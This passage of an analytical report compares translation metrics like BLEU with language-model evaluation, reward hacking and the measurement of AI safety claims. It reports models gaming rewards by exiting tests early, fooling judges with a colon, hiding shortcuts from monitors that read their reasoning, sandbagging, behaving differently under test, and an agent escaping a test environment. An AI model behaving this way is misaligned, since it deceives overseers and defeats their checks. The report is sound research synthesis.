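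The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at the start, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors outweigh that improvement. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, which peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the first curve peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 148 answers:

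| Answers to choose from | True score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.92 |
| 148 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.38 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 20 answers. Beyond 148 answers, adding more makes the chosen answer worse on average, even though its predicted score keeps rising. Quality falls here, unlike in the earlier example with normally distributed errors, because the reward model becomes less reliable as the answers become less typical.

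In the experiments, larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak true score. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not improve the true score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping training earlier. The specific numbers are now mostly of historical interest, because the reward models had at most three billion parameters and the "human" was also a model. But a developer who sees only the reward model's score still can't tell when training has passed the peak.

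### Judges, rubrics and automatic tests as rewards

One response has been to reward only what a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reasoning model trained this way. A program compared the model's final answers to math problems with the correct ones and ran tests on its code for programming problems. The developers avoided neural reward models at this stage because the model being trained might learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

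Such *verifiable rewards* remove the errors of a learned metric, but the tests can have gaps. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. In some cases it made the program exit before all the tests had run, which the grading software counted as a success. The reward was objective, but the model could earn it with code that didn't work.

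Many tasks have no answer that a program can check, so developers also use language-model judges as rewards. An occasional mistake by a judge has little effect on an average over a test set, but a model trained on the judge's scores can learn to produce the responses that trigger the mistake. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges often marked a response as correct when it contained only a single colon or words such as "Thought process:". In one training run, the model's responses shrank to short openings of this kind, which the judge kept rewarding. A judge was much harder to fool in this way when its training data included cut-off answers marked as wrong.

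Another approach is to give the judge more specific instructions. In *DeepTrans*, Wang, Meng and Zhou (2026) trained a model for free translation, which goes beyond translating word for word. Their reward model scored translations using criteria they had written in advance. A list of criteria, or *rubric*, lets developers see what they are rewarding and change it when a model exploits a loophole. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) examined answers with suspiciously high rewards after their first training runs. They added criteria against the tricks they found, such as praising the user's question, but these criteria cover only tricks that someone has noticed.

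Developers can also improve how a judge compares answers. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for translation that evaluates all the candidates for a text together instead of scoring each one separately. This suits GRPO, which uses only the differences in score within a group. Yang and colleagues report that training with their reward model improved general translation quality. Comparing candidates side by side should make fine distinctions more reliable, but it can't correct a bias that the reward model applies to every group, such as a preference for wordy translations.

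### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch cheating. Baker and colleagues penalized a model in training whenever its reasoning mentioned a plan to cheat. With too much of this pressure, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning its plans, so the monitor that read its reasoning could no longer catch it.

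*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a similar case, a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop in open discussion therefore made the model's behavior look better than it was. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

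## Could safety claims come to rest on an entrenched metric?

Safety claims could come to rest on an entrenched metric, because a law or an agreement between companies can entrench one more firmly than habit entrenched BLEU. So far, no single score is as central to arguments about AI safety as BLEU was to those about machine translation, and a measure that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 drew objections within days. A *safety claim* is a developer's or regulator's statement that a model's risk is acceptably low, together with the evidence for it. Test scores are usually part of that evidence, but getting from a score to a safety claim takes more steps than getting from a BLEU score to a claim about translation quality.

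### From a test score to a safety claim

Suppose that a model solves 10% of the tasks on a test of hacking ability, and its developer concludes that the model is too weak to be dangerous. That conclusion depends on several steps:

1. The score is accurate. Luck or faulty tasks could have lowered it.
2. The model showed what it can do. A poor harness or too few attempts can hide an ability, and so can a model that underperforms on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.
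3. The tasks represent the dangerous ability. A real attack may need skills that the test leaves out.
4. Users won't get much more out of the model than the testers did, for instance by giving it better tools.
5. The remaining risk is acceptable, given the safeguards around the model.

If each step were 90% likely to hold and the steps were independent, all five would hold 59% of the time. Some errors also matter more in a safety claim than on a leaderboard. Developers who want a high score have every reason to find the best harness, but in a safety evaluation a weak harness makes the model look safer.

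Real safety claims have a more complicated structure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its conclusion about *misalignment*, meaning goals or behavior that conflict with what the developer intended, with eight main claims. Some of them back each other up. One is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and another is that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if it existed. If the first had a 10% chance of being wrong, the second had a 20% chance, and the two were independent, both would be wrong only 2% of the time. But they may not be independent, because a model that was good at hiding its abilities could defeat both the tests and the safeguards.

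Saturation is a bigger problem for a safety claim than for a leaderboard. A saturated test can't support the argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous, because it doesn't show that the model has any relevant limit. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's ability, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks at leading labs, but it had to draw on trends across earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

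Anthropic also lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. That would weaken such evidence, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

A developer may also point to rising scores on safety benchmarks, such as tests of truthfulness or ethical judgment. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) asked whether such scores measure anything separate from a model's general ability. Across dozens of models, they calculated how closely each safety benchmark's scores followed general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, and how closely they followed the amount of computation used in training.

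The idea is easy to see with five invented models. A *rank correlation* compares two orderings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models.

| Model | Rank on capability | Rank on safety test X | Rank on safety test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 |
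| Correlation with capability | | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Anyone who knew how capable these models were could nearly predict their results on test X without running it, while test Y adds information. Many of the benchmarks Ren and colleagues examined were like test X, in that their scores correlated highly with both capability and training computation. They warned of *safetywashing*, in which a developer presents an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. They proposed that safety research focus on goals that can be empirically separated from general capability.

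The main argument for BLEU was its high correlation with human ratings. The safety benchmarks' high correlation is instead a warning, because it is with something they are not meant to measure, which means they lack discriminant validity.

The finding means that a higher score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of any separate work on safety. It is even weaker evidence about dangers that grow with capability, since a model that gives better answers about ethics may also be better at planning a cyberattack. The scores may still be accurate. A more capable model may really make fewer false statements, which benefits its users whatever the cause. A correlation across models also doesn't show that safety training had no effect, since developers may have improved capability and safety at the same time.

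A low correlation with capability wouldn't show that a benchmark is good, because a test that produced random scores would also have one. Once developers train on a safety score, they can raise it without changing the behavior it stands for. Something similar happened in Google's 2026 training incident, where openly discussed shortcuts became less common while unmentioned ones became more common.

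### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The August 2026 report covers Anthropic's models from February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

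They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a more serious doubt than a disagreement over the rating, because a method that reports "low" in either case provides no evidence. Suppose that a reader is already 80% confident that the risk is low, and that the methods correctly report a low risk 95% of the time. The value of a "low" rating then depends on how often the methods would miss a higher risk:

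| Chance of missing a higher risk | Reader's confidence after a "low" rating |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98.7% |
| 40% | 90.5% |
| 70% | 84.4% |
| 95% | 80.0% |

These numbers are invented, and METR gave no such probabilities. In the last row, the reader learns nothing from the rating, regardless of how much evidence accompanies it.

An argument from limited capability can also be correct for one model and wrong for the next, and the tests that support it are the ones most likely to saturate. This was already a problem in the August report's assessment of the risk that AI might automate AI research. According to the blog post, Anthropic kept its rating of that risk at "low" but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

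METR's reviews of that risk show that a conclusion can be right even when the published argument for it is poor. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. The claim relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample, wording and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

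By November the margin had narrowed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review or removed passages from it, but did neither. It did remove material in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A sceptical reader of a translation paper could at least recalculate its BLEU score if the translations were public.

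None of these reviews suggests that safety claims now rest on one number. Anthropic's argument combines tests, surveys, monitoring and expert judgment, and this variety makes it hard to compare with another company's argument, or with Anthropic's own from six months earlier. A single public number is attractive because it is easier to compare.

### How perplexity works

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next piece. The *loss* averages how surprised it was by the pieces that really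 came next:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually appeared, and $N$ is the number of pieces. Lower is better for both. Take the sentence "the committee approved the new budget on Tuesday", and suppose that two models have seen the first four words:

| Next word | Probability from model A | Probability from model B |
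|---|---|---|
| new | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| budget | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| on | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tuesday | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| All four multiplied | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Loss | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Perplexity | 3.16 | 2.24 |

On average, Model A is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely words each time, while for Model B the number is closer to two.

Like BLEU, perplexity is a geometric mean turned into a score, and it also depends on how text is tokenized. Suppose that model A's program splits "Tuesday" into "Tues" and "day", with probabilities of 0.125 and 0.8. These multiply to 0.1, so the model gives the sentence the same probability as before, but the perplexity falls from 3.16 to 2.51 because the program now averages over five pieces instead of four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises this problem for OpenAI's own figures, because the company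 changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Averaging over characters instead of pieces would fix the splitting problem, but different training data can still change the score.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the results, which OpenAI gave as *log-perplexity*, another name for the loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

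Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. It has no answer key or pass mark, so it can keep separating models after they have mastered a set of exam questions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), though mostly skeptical, observes that perplexity has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of computing power does not reflect.

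However, nobody knows in advance what a model with a given score will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Someone who sets a limit at 0.70 therefore knows how well a permitted model will predict text, but not what else it will be able to do.

### Limits based on perplexity

Eight days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way for people to stay in control while AI keeps improving. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarizes the two principles behind the limits. They can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow,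 and a developer must demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Altman and Brockman support perplexity as the shared measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ". They argue for a common rule as a way to coordinate. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and they write that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. A company that slows down alone falls behind, much as an author who dropped BLEU alone could no longer compare results with other papers.

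Constantin points out that the essay doesn't give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or propose a penalty for breaking the rules. These gaps leave most of the safety claim undefined. A perplexity score could establish that a model is within the limit, but someone would still have to show that models within it are safe enough.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

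Loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as assistants. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples, which compare the loss of four OpenAI models with a composite capability score that Anthropic calculated. Lorica also reports the figures for GPT-4o and o3.

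| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than the other three | 137 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while permitting o3, which was more capable. Of the six possible pairs among the four models, loss ranks one correctly and two incorrectly, and hardly separates the other three. That pairwise accuracy would be very poor for a translation metric. Four examples chosen by a critic can't show how often loss misleads in general, but Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph in a similar way. The graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason before answering.

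Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure by changing how they train, making the loss worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. For the same reason, one zero among BLEU's four precisions makes the whole score zero.

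Translation researchers tuned their systems to score better than their quality deserved, whereas a company under a perplexity limit would want its model to score worse than it deserved. Ordinary competition wouldn't expose that deception. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They are less sure about borderline cases, where a company might have good technical reasons to train for something other than predicting the next piece of text, which would also affect the score.

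The third objection is that if a rule limits only pretraining, companies can put more work into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A rule meant to reduce risk could then push developers toward the riskier method, even if every company reported its perplexity honestly.

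Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, although they prefer other ways to slow development. They expect that people would notice flagrant gaming and amend the standard, and they consider the missing second stage a reason to add further limits. They worry more that companies would accumulate better training methods while the limit held, and could then advance very quickly if someone relaxed or broke it. Even so, they argue that a temporary delay could be worthwhile.

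Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This resembles the advice to report chrF next to BLEU, but his additions are harder to measure. Tests of finished models saturate, and METR's reviews show that AI's effect on research is difficult to judge even with access to a company's internal data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes reporting how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. Outside evaluators would have to verify these figures inside the company, which Anthropic plans to allow.

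### A proxy already in law

The European Union has already written a simpler proxy into law. Article 51 of its AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The model is then classified as posing a *systemic risk*, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

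A common approximation for the computation used in pretraining is

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{pieces of training text}$$

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion pieces of text takes about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion pieces takes $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, which is over the threshold, but the model's abilities don't change in any particular way between those two points.

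*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why regulators found measures of this kind attractive. When progress came mainly from larger training runs, regulators could track the scarce chips and energy a company needed and roughly predict how capable its next model would be. This reasoning weakens when progress comes from other sources. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given level of ability, a model that once required $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations requires only $0.8 \times 10^{25}$, and falls below the threshold while remaining just as capable.

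The Act's measure is broader than perplexity in one respect. Under its recitals, the total includes computation from all activities meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, so a company can't escape it by moving work out of pretraining. But computation is only an input to training. Perplexity depends on what the model learned, so it would reflect an improvement in method that a count of operations misses.

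The law also relies on its threshold more cautiously than a safety claim would. Crossing the threshold triggers duties but doesn't ban the model, and the Act doesn't certify that models below it are safe. The European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, based on criteria such as test results and number of users. The provider of a model above the threshold can try to show that the model is an exception.

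The threshold can change without a new law. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend it by *delegated act* when needed to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

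### Would it be harder to abandon than BLEU?

A metric is harder to replace once it is written into a law or contract. A translation researcher could add a second metric to a paper in an afternoon, with an annoyed reviewer as the worst likely consequence, but a company can't choose a different legal threshold because a better one exists. Companies would also plan training runs around a limit, and hire staff and build software to document compliance. Those that had designed their models to stay under the limit would have a reason to oppose changing it. Similarly, a contract that names a benchmark score binds both parties until they renegotiate it, even if the benchmark turns out to be faulty.

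A regulator can also make everyone switch metrics at the same time, which nobody could do with BLEU because nobody was in charge of translation metrics. If the regulator announces a new measure and a date, no company has to fear being the only one to adopt it. The EU's procedure is slow by the standards of AI development, but its maximum of six months for objections is short compared with the time BLEU stayed in use after the 2006 critique. However, there is no such limit on how long officials can take beforehand to decide whether to act.

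Voluntary commitments may be too easy to change. The August risk report lists revised thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats the criticism that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility. A developer that finds a fault in its measure should be able to replace it. But the same freedom lets a developer move a threshold when a model is about to cross it, and outsiders may not be able to tell which reason led to a change.

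The faults of the new proxies are at least public from the start. Pachocki named four problems with his own proposal: companies are hard to compare, the connection to tests that people can act on is weak, it neglects later training, and it's unclear how low perplexity can go. Kaplan replied twelve days later, whereas the best-known critique of BLEU appeared four years after the metric was introduced. Early criticism gives regulators a chance to add other measures before anyone depends on the first one, but they may not take it. BLEU's users read about its faults for more than a decade and still reported it alone.

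### Checking a proxy for rare disasters

Anyone who doubted BLEU could check its scores by hiring people to read the translations. There is no similar routine check for a proxy for catastrophic risk, such as perplexity or training computation, because there is no large sample of catastrophes to test its predictions against.

Ordinary testing can't fill the gap when failures are very rare. Suppose that a model passes $n$ independent tests without a serious failure. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

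$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 3,300, which would mean about 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, a developer would need three billion tests without a failure, all representative of real use.

Real incidents can reveal a danger, as the escape that led OpenAI to pause its training did. But a period without incidents is weak evidence about the risk of a disaster that would require abilities no model has had yet.

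Developers can also deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether their methods detect it. This comes closest to the comparison with human raters, because the right answer is known in advance. Based on the company's experience with deliberately adversarial training, Anthropic's report rates severe, pervasive hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", compared with "very unlikely" when it combines all its evidence. Methods that pass this test may still miss kinds of misbehavior that developers did not think to train into the model.

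## Which remedies worked in translation research, and do they transfer?

Several practices from translation research helped expose BLEU's faults and produce better metrics, and most also suit language models. They work best when a person can judge an output in a minute or two, as with a translated paragraph. Long agent tasks and expert work take much longer to judge, so it may be better to measure whether the job got done.

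### A yearly competition on new texts

WMT's main task is a competition in which the organizers release texts, teams send back translations, and people rate the translations. Kocmi and colleagues report that it covered 60 systems in 2025. Participants submitted 36, and the organizers collected translations from another 24, including language models and popular online services, so a company couldn't avoid the comparison just by not entering.

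To reduce the chance that systems had trained on the texts, the organizers used news articles from February 2025, social media posts from March and April, and an amateur story from April. In 2026, teams had two weeks after the texts' release to submit translations.

All the 2025 texts were originally written in the language the systems translated from. Translated texts tend to keep traces of the translation process, which researchers call *translationese*. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that such texts are easier to translate and have led to false claims that machines had matched human translators.

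Recently published test texts can still be old. The two Japanese stories in the 2025 test date from 1938 and 1942, and the organizers chose them partly because an online archive had recently added them. A model's training data might have included the Japanese originals from another source, though not the new reference translations.

WMT also selected difficult texts in 2025, because easy ones no longer separated the best systems. A neural network predicted how well systems would translate each paragraph, using only the source text. The organizers averaged these predictions over each document, kept the hardest documents and removed garbled ones by hand. For speech, they discarded 90% of the candidate recordings in the first step and about two thirds of the rest in the second.

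*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Berard and colleagues, 2026) describes WMT24++, an expanded version of the 2024 test, as much easier than the 2026 test and mostly "solved" by the best systems. New, harder texts therefore helped WMT avoid saturation. But a score on unusually hard texts poorly predicts how a system handles an ordinary email. Also, a network trained on ratings of older systems may not identify what is hard for newer ones.

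Language-model benchmarks can use both practices, and some already replace their questions regularly. But if a benchmark developer selects hard questions by testing one model and keeping those it fails, that model starts at a disadvantage. WMT avoids this by judging difficulty from the source text alone.

### Marking errors

A single score from 0 to 100 doesn't show what a rater disliked. WMT therefore asks professional annotators to mark the words that are wrong. In its usual method, *Error Span Annotation* (ESA), they label each error as minor or major and then give the whole translation a score. A more detailed method, *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), also records the type of error.

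In its instructions for developers of metrics, WMT (2026) defines a minor error as an imperfection that doesn't affect the core message, such as awkward phrasing. A major error confuses or misrepresents the meaning. WMT converts the errors that a metric finds into a score as follows:

$$\text{score} = \max(0,\; 100 - 10 \times \text{major errors} - 2.5 \times \text{minor errors})$$

Applied to the two budget sentences from the start of this report, the rule reverses BLEU's ranking:

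| Output | Errors | Score from errors | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the committee approved the new budget on Monday" | One major ("Monday") | 90 | 84.1 |
| "on Tuesday the panel passed the new budget" | None | 100 | 0 |

A reader can also check the marked word against the original. The fixed penalties are crude, since a wrong date may be harmless in one text and disastrous in another. Human annotators can account for this because they choose the overall score themselves.

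### Human evaluation at WMT26

In 2025, WMT used automatic scores to decide which systems human raters would evaluate, and the human ranking then overturned the automatic one. Kocmi and colleagues had released the automatic ranking only to help participants write their papers, and warned that the human results would replace it.

The organizers changed both practices for 2026. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that people would evaluate all systems, with no automatic preselection. The organizers could still drop systems with obviously broken output and, if there were far too many entries, the worst of those outside the category for small open models (WMT, 2026). They also planned not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking (WMT, 2026).

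To make this affordable, they planned to use a new rating method and *dynamic sampling*, which adjusts the choice of translations to rate as the evaluation goes on. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the rating method. An annotator sees several translations of the same document side by side, marks the errors in each and scores each one from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Written descriptions explain the scale. For example, a score of 45 to 60 means the translation conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision.

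One study tested showing annotators several translations at once, using ten English-to-Japanese translations of 97 passages. Annotators took 77.8 seconds per passage when they saw one translation at a time and 53.7 seconds when they saw three, 31% less. Showing four saved no more time than showing three.

Suppose that 20 systems each translate 300 passages in each of WMT26's 23 language pairs. Rating every translation once would take about 2,980 hours if raters scored the translations one at a time, or 2,060 hours if they scored them in groups of three. Even the faster method would take one person about a year of full-time work.

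Showing annotators several translations together reduced disagreement only slightly. Two annotators' scores for the same translation differed by 20 points on average when they saw one translation at a time and by 17 when they saw three. The layout also affected the ranking. A professional human translation came fifth out of ten when annotators saw translations singly, but third when they saw three or four together. When it came fifth, it was only one point behind third place, so chance may explain part of the change.

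WMT26 took place in Budapest on October 28 and 29. Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the main findings paper with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", which indicates the organizers went ahead with the new approach.

One automatic judge entered that year shows why human raters were needed. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) report that their judge gave machine translations edited by people an average rank of 1.3, but gave translations people had written from scratch only 13.3. The judge may have been rewarding polished work or penalizing translators for departing from the structure of the original. Kim and colleagues concluded that only human ratings could show which.

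### A standing contest among metrics

WMT has formally run a contest among metrics since 2007. Developers use their metrics to score translations from WMT's translation competition and submit the scores before they can see the human ratings. Other researchers contribute *challenge sets*, which test whether a metric detects particular kinds of error.

It is hard to tune a metric to human ratings that don't exist yet. During the 2026 contest, the public leaderboard compared entries only with the output of a simple baseline, so developers could check that their files worked but not how well their metrics were doing. Garland and Berger also couldn't know how the new human evaluation method would affect the ratings, so they chose a judge whose accuracy changed little when they moved the cutoff between good and bad translations, even though another setting scored slightly higher on older data.

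The contest also shows when a once-favored metric has fallen behind others. In the WMT26 results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, a variant of BLEU called spBLEU scored 0.885 for ranking systems, while COMET's 2022 version scored 0.862 and its successor xCOMET 0.822. COMET had also trailed BLEU in 2025. If the field had made COMET its new default in 2022 and stopped checking, it could have ended up with another outdated metric. COMET may have declined because many developers now use it or related metrics to build their systems.

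Because WMT publishes its human ratings, researchers can also run checks of their own. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used the 2025 ratings for translations into Chinese and Russian. For each text they drew eight translations at random and asked how well six learned metrics and several judges could put them in order. They measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*:

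$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order as the human ratings} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Guessing would give a value of 0. The best learned metric reached 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian. Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing two translations at a time, reached 0.22 and 0.31. It picked people's top-rated translation 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian, compared with 12.5% by chance.

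These low figures partly reflect noise in the human scores, but a developer who uses such a judge to choose a single translation should still expect many mistakes. Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to select the translations they entered at WMT26, so a ranking by a similar judge would probably have favored their system.

The contest had less influence on what researchers reported, as BLEU's long dominance shows. A contest for language-model judges would be easy to set up and would probably produce better judges, but conferences or customers would still have to ask for them.

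### Problems with human ratings

WMT checks everything else against human evaluation, which is itself far from perfect. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) use the history of translation research to warn language model developers about the problems with human evaluation.

One problem is that comparisons between pairs often don't add up to a consistent ranking. Suppose that three raters rank three translations as follows:

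| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose that, of three raters, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. There is no winner, even though each rater is consistent. Asking for scores instead avoids this circle, because averages can always be put in order, but the order may still depend on small differences in how people use the scale.

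Raters also struggle when the criteria are unclear. Saphra and colleagues note that people's scores for fluency and adequacy tend to rise and fall together, which suggests that raters have trouble separating the two. Clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a scale with fixed steps helped somewhat in a smaller experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, where raters still saw one translation at a time. The average difference between raters fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, and each passage took about 16 seconds longer.

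Some disagreement would remain even with perfect instructions. One reader may want a translation to keep the author's rudeness, while another prefers a polite version. An average score hides such differences and can obscure minority views. The problem is worse for language models, which also answer questions about politics and ethics.

Raters may also reward fluent text at the expense of accuracy, particularly when they give only one overall preference. A model trained on their choices can then learn to write smoothly instead of correctly. Having raters mark errors against the source text should reduce this bias, but only if they have the expertise to find them.

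In a test by Tencent, ten annotators with a background in English rated Chinese and English translations. On average, they agreed with experts about which translation in a pair was better only 54.7% of the time. Tencent's automatic judge agreed with the experts 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators did. The experts had based their scores on revised versions of the annotators' scores, which should have raised the annotators' agreement with them.

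Ratings become less informative as outputs improve. Kreutzer and colleagues found that ties on Chatbot Arena rose from 29% of votes in 2023 to 40% in 2024 across the six most common languages.

### A checklist for language models

Kreutzer and colleagues turned the lessons of translation research into a checklist for multilingual language models. It has five main recommendations, and they tested the reasons for each:

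| Recommendation | Example from their experiments |
|---|---|
| Use prompts originally written in the language being tested, or check the translations carefully | Translating the prompts changed the gap between two models |
| Test whether a difference is significant and large enough to matter | 300 prompts could not separate two models in Chinese |
| Report results for each language and task as well as the average | Mixtral-8x7B came second overall, but fourth in languages with fewer than 10 million speakers |
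| Look at where the models differ | Aya Expanse 8B beat Qwen2.5 7B overall, but lost on math and puzzles |
| Publish the exact prompts, outputs and software versions | With one instruction, Aya Expanse led Llama 3.1 8B by 0.7 points on a German test; with another, it trailed by 8.7 |

The experiment on translated prompts compared Aya Expanse 8B with Gemma 2 9B in five languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. The effect of translating the prompts into another language and back depended on the translator:

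| Translator | Quality of translated prompts (XCOMET) | Change in the gap between win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 93.65 | 0.02 |
| Command A | 92.80 | 0.05 |
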